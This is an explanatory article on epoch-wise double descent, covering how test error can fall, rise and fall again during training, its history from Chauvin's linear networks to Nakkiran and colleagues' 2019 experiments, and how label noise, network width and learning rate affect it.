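# Epoch-wise double descent: why test performance can peak, fall and rise again during training

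## What is epoch-wise double descent?

Epoch-wise double descent is a pattern in which a neural network's error on examples outside its training data falls, rises, then falls again as training continues on the same data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues described it under that name in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), after seeing it in image classifiers such as ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network. It matters in practice because people usually stop training when this error starts to rise, so they can miss the second fall.

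### Training, testing and overfitting

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a classifier, a researcher collects examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "frog" or "ship", and splits them into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the parameters using only the training set. Performance on the test set then estimates how well the network will do on new examples of the same kind. Researchers call this generalisation. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, and a run can last a dozen epochs or a hundred thousand. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during a run.

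Test accuracy is the share of test examples the network gets right, and test error is the share it gets wrong. Test loss, usually cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct answer. Networks are trained to lower the loss on the training set rather than to raise accuracy directly, because accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

Overfitting occurs when a model's fit to the training set keeps improving while its performance on other data gets worse. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme example, in which a network learns to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy images, with 150 more held back. It ends with 100% accuracy on the 12 and 72.7% on the 150. The loss on the held-back images reaches its lowest value, 0.456, at epoch 277, then climbs to 0.573 by epoch 400, when training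 ends. Nobody can tell from these 400 epochs whether the loss would have fallen again by epoch 4,000, because ordinary overfitting looks the same as the initial fall and rise of a double descent.

The classical explanation of the rise is the bias-variance trade-off. Bias is the error a model makes because it is too simple for the pattern in the data. Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of one particular training set, and another sample would have produced different mistakes. For squared error the sum is exact:

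expected test error = bias² + variance + noise that no model can remove

As a model becomes more complex, its bias falls and its variance rises, so its total test error first falls and then rises in a U shape. Training for longer has much the same effect as adding complexity, since a network that has had more updates can fit finer details of its training set. On this account, there is one best time to stop training, and test error only rises after it.

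Early stopping puts that advice into practice. The researcher sets aside a validation set, separate from the test set, and checks performance on it after each epoch. In the common version, which *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) calls patience-based, training ends once the validation score has gone a fixed number of epochs without improving, and the researcher keeps the best checkpoint. If that number is small, the rule will probably catch the first descent and miss the second, as Stephenson and Lee (2021) point out in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*.

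Two more terms come up in nearly every experiment on the subject. Label noise means that a fraction of the training examples have wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues gave each example, with some probability, a random incorrect label. They did this once, before training, so the wrong labels stayed fixed and a network could memorise them. Labels redrawn every epoch would give it nothing stable to fit. Interpolation means fitting the training set, including the wrong labels, with error at or near zero. CIFAR-10, the usual test bed, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 20% label noise, about 10,000 of them have wrong labels, so a network that has learned only the true classes still has a training error of about 20%. To interpolate, it also has to memorise those wrong labels.

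### The three phases

In a hypothetical training run, the test error starts at 90%, falls to 20% by epoch 12, climbs to 27% by epoch 40, and then slowly falls to 22% by epoch 1,000. These three phases are the first descent, a rise that looks like overfitting, and the second descent.

Measured by test accuracy, the same run starts at 10%, rises to 80% at epoch 12, drops to 73% and recovers to 78%. The first maximum is the early peak, the fall after it is the dip, and the recovery is the second rise, or late generalisation. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025) plot accuracy in *Forget Me Not*, so they call the pattern a double ascent.

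On an accuracy curve, "peak" means the best point early in training (epoch 12 here), but on an error curve it means the worst point in the middle of training (epoch 40). Papers mix the two meanings. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues in one place write "peak in test performance" to mean the top of the error curve, where performance is lowest.

Loss can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network sorts images into two classes and the test set has five images. The table gives the probability that the network assigns to each image's correct class at three invented checkpoints. The network classifies an image correctly if that probability is above 0.5, and the loss for the image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability.

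| | Epoch 10 | Epoch 50 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images A to D, each | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Image E | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Test accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean test loss | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

By epoch 50 the network has become more confident in all its predictions, including the one it gets wrong, and that single image contributes almost all of the loss. By epoch 200 it is slightly less confident in the wrong prediction, and the loss has fallen below its starting value. The loss therefore rises and then falls during the run, while accuracy stays constant.

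*Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks* (Venter, Theunissen and Davel, 2021) reports that average test loss commonly rises in classifiers while accuracy holds steady or improves. According to a summary by Apicella and colleagues, the paper found that the cause is a small group of examples with extremely large losses. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments). Its validation loss began to rise, but its accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving. Accuracy on these tests depends only on whether the right option gets more probability than the wrong ones. The model was giving less probability to right and wrong options alike, but the gap in favour of the right ones kept widening. A hump in a loss curve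 is therefore weak evidence about accuracy, so it helps to check which of the two a paper has plotted.

### What counts as an instance

Plenty of curves fall, rise and fall again for uninteresting reasons. A curve counts as epoch-wise double descent only under these conditions:

- It follows one model through one training run.
- The training data stay the same and repeat every epoch. If new examples arrive halfway through, a late improvement may simply come from them.
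- The test examples come from one distribution throughout, the same one as the training examples. Language models that train further on mathematics can also dip and recover on coding and instruction-following benchmarks, as *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports, but those curves measure transfer to other tasks.
- One metric worsens and then recovers, and both movements are larger than the differences between repeated runs. A rise in loss followed by a gain in accuracy does not qualify.

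The last condition is the easiest to skip. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, give somewhat different curves. Stephenson and Lee therefore trained ten seeds for each setting and plotted the mean with its standard deviation. Small test sets add noise of their own. An accuracy of 72.7% on 150 images, as in the textbook example, has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so a three-point dip on a test set that small could easily be noise. For comparison, an accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. Comparisons between two checkpoints on the same images are usually less noisy than these figures suggest, because most images get the same result both times.

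The second descent need not bring the error back down to its first minimum. Stephenson and Lee sort training curves by whether the error descends twice and whether its lowest point comes before the end of training. The four combinations are a steady fall, a fall followed by a lasting rise, a double descent that ends at its lowest point, and a double descent that never falls below its first minimum. The invented run above, which reaches a minimum of 20% and finishes at 22%, is of the last type. It still counts as epoch-wise double descent, although stopping at epoch 12 would have given a lower error. In grokking, test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted its training set and then climbs. Grokking falls outside the definition because it has no early peak.

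Model-wise double descent is the same fall, rise and fall in test error, plotted against model size instead of training time. Each point on the curve is a different network, trained for as long as the others. OpenAI plots test error against both model size and number of training steps on a single chart. Fixing the number of steps and increasing model size gives the model-wise curve, and fixing the model and increasing the number of steps gives the epoch-wise one. Nakkiran and colleagues connect the two through what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of samples that a training procedure can fit with average training error below a small threshold (they used 0.1). A bigger network can fit more samples, and so can the same network trained for more epochs. The analogy is limited because a model-wise curve compares networks at the end of training, while the epoch-wise form,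 as *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) stresses, requires an account of the whole course of learning.

### Two meanings of "forgetting"

Researchers use "forgetting" for two different things, and both turn up around dips in performance.

Example forgetting concerns single examples of the task the network is training on. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counts a forgetting event whenever the network classifies an example correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. That work followed training examples. For double descent the interesting cases are test examples, and here Stern and colleagues supply a measure, the forget fraction: the share of the test set that the network gets right at epoch *e* but wrong at the end of training. Write it as F, and write L for the share that it gets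 wrong at epoch *e* and right at the end. Then

final accuracy = accuracy at epoch *e* + L − F

In the invented run, accuracy is 80% at the early peak and 78% at the end. The network could have lost 2% of the test set and gained nothing, or lost 9% and gained a different 7%. These cases can't be distinguished from the accuracy curve alone. Networks can also forget examples without a dip in accuracy, since Stern and colleagues measured forgetting in runs whose test accuracy kept improving.

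The other meaning of forgetting is the loss of prior abilities, which the literature mostly calls catastrophic forgetting. It arises in fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) defines it as a substantial degradation on tasks or languages absent from the fine-tuning data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds that the damage can extend to reasoning, robustness and safety behaviour. Here the training data have changed, and the test measures something the new data do not teach. A model can lose prior abilities while its accuracy on the new task rises without a dip, so evidence of one kind of forgetting is not evidence of the other.

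### Where one phase ends and the next begins

When a test-error curve is jagged, researchers need a rule for locating its turning points. Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) define one in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, starting from parameters already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They needed to divide the run into phases to study whether the network's reliance on shapes or textures shifted along with the test error.

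They divided training into phases at points where the test error curve goes flat. For each epoch *i*, they computed |e_i − e_(i+5)|, the absolute difference between the test error at that epoch and the error five epochs later. Phase 1 ends at the first epoch where this difference is 0.1 or less. Phase 2 runs from there to the next epoch that meets the same threshold, and Phase 3 is everything after. With errors in per cent, 0.1 corresponds to ten test images out of 10,000. The rule put Phase 1 at epochs 2 to 12, Phase 2 at 12 to 41 and Phase 3 at 41 to 1,000.

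This works well enough, but it relies on the analyst already knowing the curve's shape. The absolute difference is equally small at a minimum and a maximum, so only the order of the flat spots identifies them. A curve that kept falling except for two pauses would also be split into three phases. A broad first minimum could meet the threshold at several epochs in a row, which would end Phase 2 almost as soon as it began. Iwase and colleagues also describe Phase 1 as lasting until the test error reaches its minimum, which works in their setup because the second descent never went below the first minimum. In a run that ended at its lowest error, Phase 1 would last for all of training under that description.

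Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, divided training into phases according to which labels the network was fitting. They trained a seven-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise and tracked the training loss separately for correctly and wrongly labelled images. Up to epoch 100, the network fitted only the correct labels. From epoch 100 to about 7,000, it fitted the wrong ones too, and the test loss rose. From 7,000 to 100,000, with the wrong labels well fitted, the test loss fell again. Dividing training this way gives more information about what causes each phase, but it requires knowing which labels are wrong, which people rarely know outside an experiment.

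The second descent begins at epoch 41 in one study and at epoch 7,000 in the other, although both used the same photographs. Epoch numbers from one setup are therefore a poor guide to timing in another. The two studies used different networks, noise levels and metrics. Kubo and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times smaller than Iwase and colleagues did, and their larger batches meant about 98 parameter updates per epoch instead of about 391.

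## Who proposed it, and what did the first experiments show?

Chauvin's 1990 paper, *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, showed mathematically that a network's validation error could fall, rise and fall again during training. Nakkiran and colleagues named the pattern almost thirty years later.

### Chauvin's linear networks

Chauvin's network is linear, so its output is its input multiplied by a matrix of weights. Its task is to recover a signal from an input made up of that signal plus noise. The signal varies more in some directions of the input space than in others, with variance λ_i along direction *i*. The noise has the same variance in every direction, but this variance is larger in the validation set (ν′) than in the training set (ν).

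Under Chauvin's assumptions the directions do not interact, and a single number α_i describes how much of the input the network passes on along direction *i*. Gradient descent, the standard method of changing weights in small steps that lower the training error, moves α_i towards λ_i/(λ_i + ν), and it gets there faster when λ_i is large. After *k* steps the validation error is

E′(k) = Σ_i [ λ_i (1 − α_i(k))² + ν′ α_i(k)² ]

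The first term measures lost signal and the second measures noise that gets through. Because the validation set is noisier, its error along direction *i* is lowest at λ_i/(λ_i + ν′), which is below the value α_i approaches during training. If α_i starts at zero, it passes the best value, so the validation error falls and then rises. If α_i starts above the value it approaches, it only decreases, and so does the validation error.

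Chauvin worked through a case with a strong direction (λ = 17) and a weak one (λ = 1.7), where ν = 2 and ν′ = 10. The strong direction started at α = 0. When the weak direction started between 0.6 and 0.8, the total error had a minimum, then a maximum, then another minimum. For a start at 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives an error of 23.5 before training, 11.7 after 7 steps, 12.2 after 16 steps and 10.8 in the long run. The strong direction learns about five times as fast as the weak one and soon overfits, but slow improvement in the weak direction later outweighs the overfitting. When the weak direction started at 0.4 or lower, the error had only one minimum. Chauvin wrote that the first minimum is probably always the lowest in this linear setting, but the run that starts at 0.8 ends at 10.8, below its first minimum of 11.7.

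Chauvin also trained networks to label phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from spectrograms. Some had hidden layers, including non-linear ones, and others had none. All went through several minima and maxima when training continued far beyond the usual length, and the curves depended heavily on the starting weights. Occasionally a late minimum was deeper than the first. The paper gives no curves or error figures for these runs, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was.

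A year later, in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, Baldi and Chauvin proved that, under certain simple assumptions, the validation error of networks of this kind has a unique minimum if the starting weights are small enough. In that case, there is a single best time to stop training, and a second descent cannot occur.

Nakkiran and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed epoch-wise double descent before. Later researchers disagree. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* cites the 1991 paper for the pattern, and notes that it appeared there in a network that had no more parameters than training examples.

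The later researchers seem right about the curve itself. Chauvin described its shape, placed it late in training, traced it to parts of the network that learn at different speeds, and saw something like it in non-linear networks. But the worked example needs a large starting weight and a validation set with five times the noise of the training set, which arguably violates the condition that both sets come from the same distribution. Chauvin's explanation also doesn't involve label noise or interpolation, which are both central to the 2019 account.

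### Peaks over sample size and model size

A separate line of work, mostly by physicists, found a peak in test error that depended on the number of training examples relative to parameters, not on training time. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to artificial data. When many settings of the weights fitted the data equally well, their method chose the smallest weights. As they added training examples, test error fell, rose and fell again. Manfred Opper and colleagues proved in 1990 that, for very large networks in particular settings, error peaks where the ratio of examples to parameters equals one and falls on either side. Nakkiran and colleagues credit two later surveys by Opper, from 1995 and 2001, with describing similar behaviour. The peak isn't universal; Loog and colleagues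 point out that linear support vector machines, another kind of classifier, improved steadily in the same early experiments.

In *Dynamics of Training* (1996), Bos and Opper calculated the test error of a linear network after every training step. A second, non-linear network had labelled the training examples. With 300 examples and 200 weights, training error kept falling while test error fell and then rose. The labels contained no noise, so the overfitting came from the mismatch between a linear learner and a non-linear rule. The number of steps needed to fully fit the data grew without limit as the number of examples approached the number of weights. Their published test error curve has no second descent.

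Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, gave an exact formula for a linear network that learns from noisy labels:

E(t) = (1/N) Σ_i [ (σ_w² + σ_0²) e^(−2λ_i t/τ) + (σ_ε²/λ_i)(1 − e^(−λ_i t/τ))² ] + σ_ε²

Here *N* is the number of weights, λ_i measures how much the training inputs vary along direction *i*, and τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. σ_w², σ_0² and σ_ε² are the variances of the true weights, the starting weights and the label noise. The first term in the brackets is what the network has yet to learn, which decays to zero. The second is the noise it has fitted, which grows towards σ_ε²/λ_i. Directions with small λ_i are therefore the slowest to learn, and they add the most error from noise once learned.

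This formula explains why the peak occurs where the number of examples equals the number of weights. There, many of the λ_i are close to zero but not exactly zero, so long training fits a lot of noise. With more weights than examples, some λ_i are exactly zero, so the network learns nothing in those directions, and the rest are well above zero. Advani and Saxe concluded that making a network either smaller or larger reduces the harm from training too long, and simulations with non-linear networks supported this. Their example training curve still has a single best stopping time, after which the error rises.

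Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, argued that the peak is a general feature of how test error changes with model size, and named the pattern double descent. Practitioners routinely trained networks large enough to fit every training example, and these networks predicted well, although the U-shaped curve implies they should not. Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U is only the left part of a longer curve. At the interpolation threshold, a model is just large enough to fit its training set, and its test error is high. Beyond that size the error falls again, typically below the bottom of the U.

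Their clearest evidence came from random Fourier features, which amount to a two-layer network whose random first layer stays fixed. They fitted this model to 10,000 handwritten MNIST digits. With 10,000 features it could not classify new digits, but with many more it beat the best of the small models. When they trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits in ten classes, its test error peaked at around 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve.

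Belkin and colleagues explained the second descent by the size of the fitted coefficients. At the threshold, a model needs large coefficients to pass through every training point, and the function swings wildly between those points. More features allow a smoother function through the same points. Belkin and colleagues suggested that people had missed the peak partly because it is narrow and partly because early stopping hides it. Loog and colleagues replied that people had not overlooked the peak, and that Robert Duin had published similar curves from real data in 2000. They agreed, however, that the new results for neural networks and random forests went well beyond the older ones.

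### Effective model complexity

A network has the same number of parameters at epoch 10 as at epoch 1,000, so a parameter count can't account for changes during a run. Nakkiran and colleagues replaced it with effective model complexity, or EMC. They defined it for a training procedure *T*, which includes the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) and the length of training:

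EMC(T) = max { n : E[training error of T on n samples] ≤ ε }

The expectation E is an average over training sets of *n* samples from the same source, and ε is the threshold of 0.1, which they admitted they had no principled way to choose. If *n* now stands for the size of the actual training set, their hypothesis has three regimes:

- **Under-parameterised**, where EMC is well below *n*. Any change to the procedure that raises EMC lowers test error.
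- **Critically parameterised**, where EMC is close to *n*. A change that raises EMC may lower test error or raise it.
- **Over-parameterised**, where EMC is well above *n*. Any change that raises EMC lowers test error.

Because EMC rises with training time, a single run can pass through all three regimes. For example, a network trained on 50,000 images might be able to fit at most 5,000 such images in 10 epochs, 50,000 in 100 epochs and 300,000 in 1,000 epochs. Under the hypothesis, its test error would fall during the early epochs, may rise around epoch 100, and would fall again towards epoch 1,000.

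EMC also depends on the labels. Random wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones, so label noise lowers EMC and should move the peak to larger models or later epochs. Two older measures of flexibility, Rademacher complexity and VC dimension, do not depend on the training procedure, so Nakkiran and colleagues argued that neither could describe a change over epochs.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis is loose in places. They had no definition of "sufficiently" above or below *n* and did not fully understand what sets the width of the critical regime. Since test error may move either way in that regime, a run without a hump does not contradict the hypothesis, but a rise in test error far from the point of interpolation would. To check where the peak fell, they plotted test error and training error over the same grid of model sizes and epochs. In a blog post, they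 reported that the ridge of high test error matched the line where the models could just fit the training set.

They also gave an intuitive explanation for the peak. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels destroys its overall structure. Well beyond the threshold, many models fit the data, including some that fit the wrong labels and still predict well. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, tends to find these models "for reasons we don't yet understand".

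An experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues supports the claim about sensitivity to noise. They trained groups of five ResNet18s, making a different random 15% of the labels wrong for each network, and combined each group's predictions by vote. Voting helped most near the threshold, as expected if networks there make large mistakes that depend on which labels are wrong.

The blog post illustrates the other part with polynomials. A polynomial of moderately high degree, just able to pass through a set of noisy points, fits the underlying curve badly, while one of degree 1,000 passes through the same points and stays close to the curve. A reader commented that this depends on how the polynomials are scaled. With a different and equally natural scaling, the degree-1,000 fit is also bad. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that the scaling matters, but they thought, based on the analysis of linear regression,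 that double descent would still occur. Extra capacity therefore helps only if the training method tends to find good solutions.

The intuition is harder to apply to training time. A larger network can represent more functions than a smaller one, but training a network for longer only increases the number of functions it has had time to reach, not the number it can represent. This increase does not by itself explain why a network that has just fitted its wrong labels should then move to a better solution. Later experiments that remove the dip test the EMC account more directly.

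### The experiments over training time

Nakkiran and colleagues credit Christopher Olah with suggesting the plot of model size against epochs that led them to look at training time. In their main test, they trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise for up to 4,000 epochs. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a constant learning rate of 0.0001. They augmented the data by randomly shifting and mirroring the training images, and each altered copy kept the original image's label, right or wrong.

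The curves took three forms, depending on width:

- In small networks, test error fell throughout. These networks never came close to fitting the training set, so they stayed in the under-parameterised regime.
- In medium networks, test error followed a U. They only just reached a training error near zero by the end, and stopping early would have given the best result.
- In large networks, test error fell, rose as the network approached interpolation, and fell again.

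The hypothesis predicts this order. The medium networks are the least certain case, because training stopped at 4,000 epochs and their error might have fallen later.

They then trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also trained a five-layer convolutional network (CNN) on CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. The CNN had twice the width they treat as standard for the ResNet. They trained it with SGD for 500,000 steps, or roughly 1,280 epochs, with a learning rate proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps taken. The noise ranged from 0 to 20% across these settings, and higher noise gave a more pronounced peak.

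At 10% noise, the second descent could bring the error below its first minimum by the end of training. In the blog post, Nakkiran and colleagues noted that their results appear to conflict with the view of training as a learning phase followed by an overfitting phase.

The choice of optimiser made little difference to whether the pattern appeared. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, they trained ResNet18 with Adam, plain SGD and SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. They combined each optimiser with three learning-rate schedules and varied the starting rate. The schedules were a constant rate, an inverse-square-root rate, and a rate that drops whenever the training loss stops improving. Double descent appeared reliably in all nine combinations, and the peak moved with the point of interpolation. They describe five repeated trials for some of their plots over model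 size but none for these training curves, though random variation is unlikely to explain a peak that appears under every optimiser and schedule.

Most of their plots score networks against the true test labels, but the first one uses test labels with the same 15% noise as the training set. This raises every error on the chart without changing the shape of the curve. With ten classes, a network with a true error of 10% would show an error of about 23%, because it would also be marked wrong on most of the mislabeled examples.

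### Where the pattern did not appear

The summary in the paper's appendix shows how much the results depended on label noise. The table below groups its main entries for networks trained on the ordinary task.

| Data | Network | Added label noise | Double descent over epochs | Double descent over model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5-layer CNN, SGD | 0% | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-layer CNN, SGD | 10%, 20% | Yes | Yes |
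| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 0% | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 10%, 15%, 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 0% | No | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 10%, 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 5-layer CNN, SGD | 0% | No | Yes |
| Translation, two language pairs | Transformer, Adam | 0% | No | Yes |

Every setting with a second descent over epochs had at least 10% added label noise. The peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues report "even without label noise" are over model size. On clean CIFAR-100, ResNet18 has a peak over model size but none over epochs. The hypothesis is consistent with this difference, because it allows either outcome in the critical regime, but does not explain it.

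The translation models were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation. One set was trained on about 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from talks, and another on 200,000 English–French pairs. Test loss was much lower with early stopping than after the full 80,000 training steps, so it had risen and not recovered. These results are weak evidence about transformers in general because nobody added wrong translations to the data, and the image classifiers did not show the pattern without added noise either. The loss might also have fallen again if training had continued past 80,000 steps.

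Nakkiran and colleagues argued that label noise stands in for a more fundamental cause, misspecification, which is anything that makes the data hard for the model family to describe. In their thought experiment, a fixed but very complicated rule changes some labels, so a perfect classifier could still predict every one. For a network that can't learn the rule, these labels are effectively random noise, so its test error should follow the same double descent. The argument is plausible, and Bos and Opper's linear network had already overfitted for this kind of reason. But in 2019 the only evidence for it from deep networks concerned model size. Later studies looked for the pattern at lower noise levels and in clean data.

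### Other ways of crossing the threshold

If EMC is the right variable, other changes to the training procedure should also produce a peak, and several did. Data augmentation makes a training set harder to fit, and it moved the peak over model size towards larger CNNs. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also makes fitting harder. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied its strength in ResNet18s trained with 20% label noise, they saw a pattern much like the one for model size, although they called this result preliminary. They also trained ResNet18s on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images without label noise, which they had altered to fool the network. Errors on test images altered in the same way peaked at an intermediate model size.

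Surprisingly, adding training data sometimes didn't help, or even made test performance worse. A larger training set usually lowers test error, but it also takes a larger model to fit, so the peak in test error moves to larger models. For some transformers of intermediate size, this shift outweighed the usual improvement, and training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000. For some CNNs the two effects cancelled out, and four times as many images brought no improvement.

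Random Fourier features gave the clearest check, because their effective model complexity (EMC) equals the number of features. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, test error peaked where the number of features equalled the number of training examples, whichever of the two the researchers varied.

Most of these peaks disappear if researchers keep each model's best checkpoint instead of its last one. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a run that ends before the network fits its training set never raises EMC to *n*. The exception was ResNet18 on clean CIFAR-100, where test error still rose and fell again as model size increased, even when Nakkiran and colleagues used each network's best epoch.

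## Under which conditions does it appear?

Image classifiers usually show epoch-wise double descent only when some training labels are wrong and the network is wide enough to memorise them. The learning rate also has to be low enough for the network to finish memorising. Outside image classification, researchers have seen the pattern without adding wrong labels to the data.

### Label noise and width

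In the 2019 experiments, the lowest level of label noise that produced a second descent over epochs was 10%. Stephenson and Lee tested levels from 0 to 10% by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at widths of 4, 32, 64 and 92 (the standard width is 64, and the parameter count grows with the square of the width). They ran each combination ten times, with a different set of wrong labels and different starting parameters each time.

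Without added label noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. Widths 4 and 32 showed little or no double descent at any noise level. At widths 64 and 92, test error showed a small hump at 2.5% noise (about 1,250 wrong labels out of 50,000) and strong double descent at higher noise levels.

The noise level also determined which of the two minima was lower. At width 64, the error was lowest at the end of training for noise levels of 2.5% to 5%, and at width 92 this range extended to 7.5%. At 10% noise, both widths still showed clear double descent, but the first minimum was lower. Stephenson and Lee had expected both thresholds from a simplified linear model. The same model predicts that the pattern disappears again in very large networks. They did not observe this, perhaps because their networks were too small.

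The lower threshold is uncertain because the hump at 2.5% noise was about as large as the usual fluctuations in test error. The effect may begin at a lower noise level and only become visible at 2.5%. The upper threshold depends on the setup, since test error ended below its first minimum in some of Nakkiran and colleagues' runs at 10% noise. One difference is that Stephenson and Lee used SGD, while Nakkiran and colleagues used Adam for their main ResNet18 runs in 2019.

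Stephenson and Lee left out CIFAR-100 because its original labels are known to be much noisier or more ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10. This makes the 2019 result on CIFAR-100 more puzzling, because ResNet18 showed no second descent there without added noise. It might have shown one if a few per cent of wrong labels were enough in any dataset.

Other architectures also have a width threshold, but its value differs. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise showed epoch-wise double descent above a base width of 15. In narrower networks, neither test error nor training loss decreased within 4,000 epochs. The suggested reason is that width affects whether a network can fit its training set.

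Epoch-wise double descent can also occur in networks with fewer parameters than training examples. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) showed this theoretically and experimentally in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, and Chauvin's results on linear networks had already suggested it. Image classifiers probably need to be wide so that they can memorise wrong labels before training ends, so a narrow network that shows no second descent after 4,000 epochs might still show one later.

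### Learning rate

If the learning rate is too high, test error can rise and then stay high. Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, found this while studying networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers. Multiplying the weights before such a step by any positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. Its length still affects how quickly training changes that direction, which leads to the following definition:

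effective learning rate = learning rate / (length of the weight vector)²

In ordinary training the length drifts, so the effective rate drifts even when the learning rate is constant. Kodryan and colleagues held the length fixed and trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs at each of many effective rates. At low rates, the training loss fell towards zero. At medium rates, it oscillated around a level well above zero. At the highest rates, the network did no better than guessing.

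The toy function αx²/(x² + y²), which has its minimum of zero at x = 0, shows why the border between low and medium learning rates is sharp. Gradient descent reaches the minimum if the effective learning rate η is below 1/α. Above 1/α, the steps overshoot and the function's value settles at ½(α − 1/η) instead. With α = 4, the border is at η = 0.25, and at η = 0.5 the value stays at 1 however long training continues.

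Kodryan and colleagues then gave 20% of the training images a random label, which left about 18% with a wrong label because a random label is sometimes correct. At low effective rates, test error fell, rose and fell again. The average size of the gradient, which they use to measure how sharply curved the loss is, peaked at about the same time. Raising the rate made the double descent more distinct until the rate crossed the border. Beyond it, the second descent vanished and test error stayed at its peak.

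They conjecture that training has to pass through a region where the loss curves steeply, and that large steps cannot get through it. If so, a network stuck at the peak would look permanently overfitted, although a lower learning rate might get it past the peak. When they lowered the rate for stuck networks on data without added noise, the training loss fell. In more conventional training of a ResNet18, with momentum, weight decay and augmented images, the border was at a constant learning rate of about 0.01.

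Dubost, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing*, also found that the pattern disappeared at high learning rates, but in a different way. They trained a small convolutional network to tell airplanes from ships. At the default learning rates of the Adam and Adadelta optimisers, the loss on held-out images fell to a low value without a hump. As they reduced the rates by successive factors of ten, a hump gradually appeared.

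Part of the explanation may be how often Dubost and colleagues measured the loss. At a higher learning rate, the same progress takes fewer epochs, so a short hump can fall between two measurements. They call this aliasing and demonstrated it on a second task, forecasting epileptic seizures. At one learning rate, they saw a hump when they measured the loss every epoch but not when they measured it every 30 epochs. They could not tell whether a higher learning rate removes the hump or only makes it short enough for the measurements to miss.

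The two findings are compatible. Test performance did not recover in Kodryan and colleagues' experiments because the high learning rates stopped the network from fitting its training set. Dubost and colleagues saw no dip because their default rates let the network reach a good solution.

### Noise in the held-out labels

Dubost and colleagues also claim that a double descent requires wrong labels in the held-out set as well as the training set. Each of their two sets had 300 images, half of them labelled "airplane" and half "ship". In the noisy version of a set, 30 of the images labelled "airplane" were actually ships. They tried all four combinations:

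| | Clean held-out labels | Noisy held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training labels | No double descent | No double descent |
| Noisy training labels | No double descent, sometimes a plateau | Double descent |

Epoch-wise double descent does not generally require noisy test labels. Most of the 2019 plots measure performance against the true test labels, and the pattern is clear in them. Stephenson and Lee saw it in an experiment with noisy training labels and an unmodified test set. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, also found it with noisy training labels and clean test labels, and it disappeared when they removed the training noise.

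The disagreement probably comes from the choice of metric, since Dubost and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss and the other experiments include plots of test error. Wrong labels in the test set, as in the 2019 plot with noisy test labels, raise an error curve without changing its shape, so they can't create or remove a hump.

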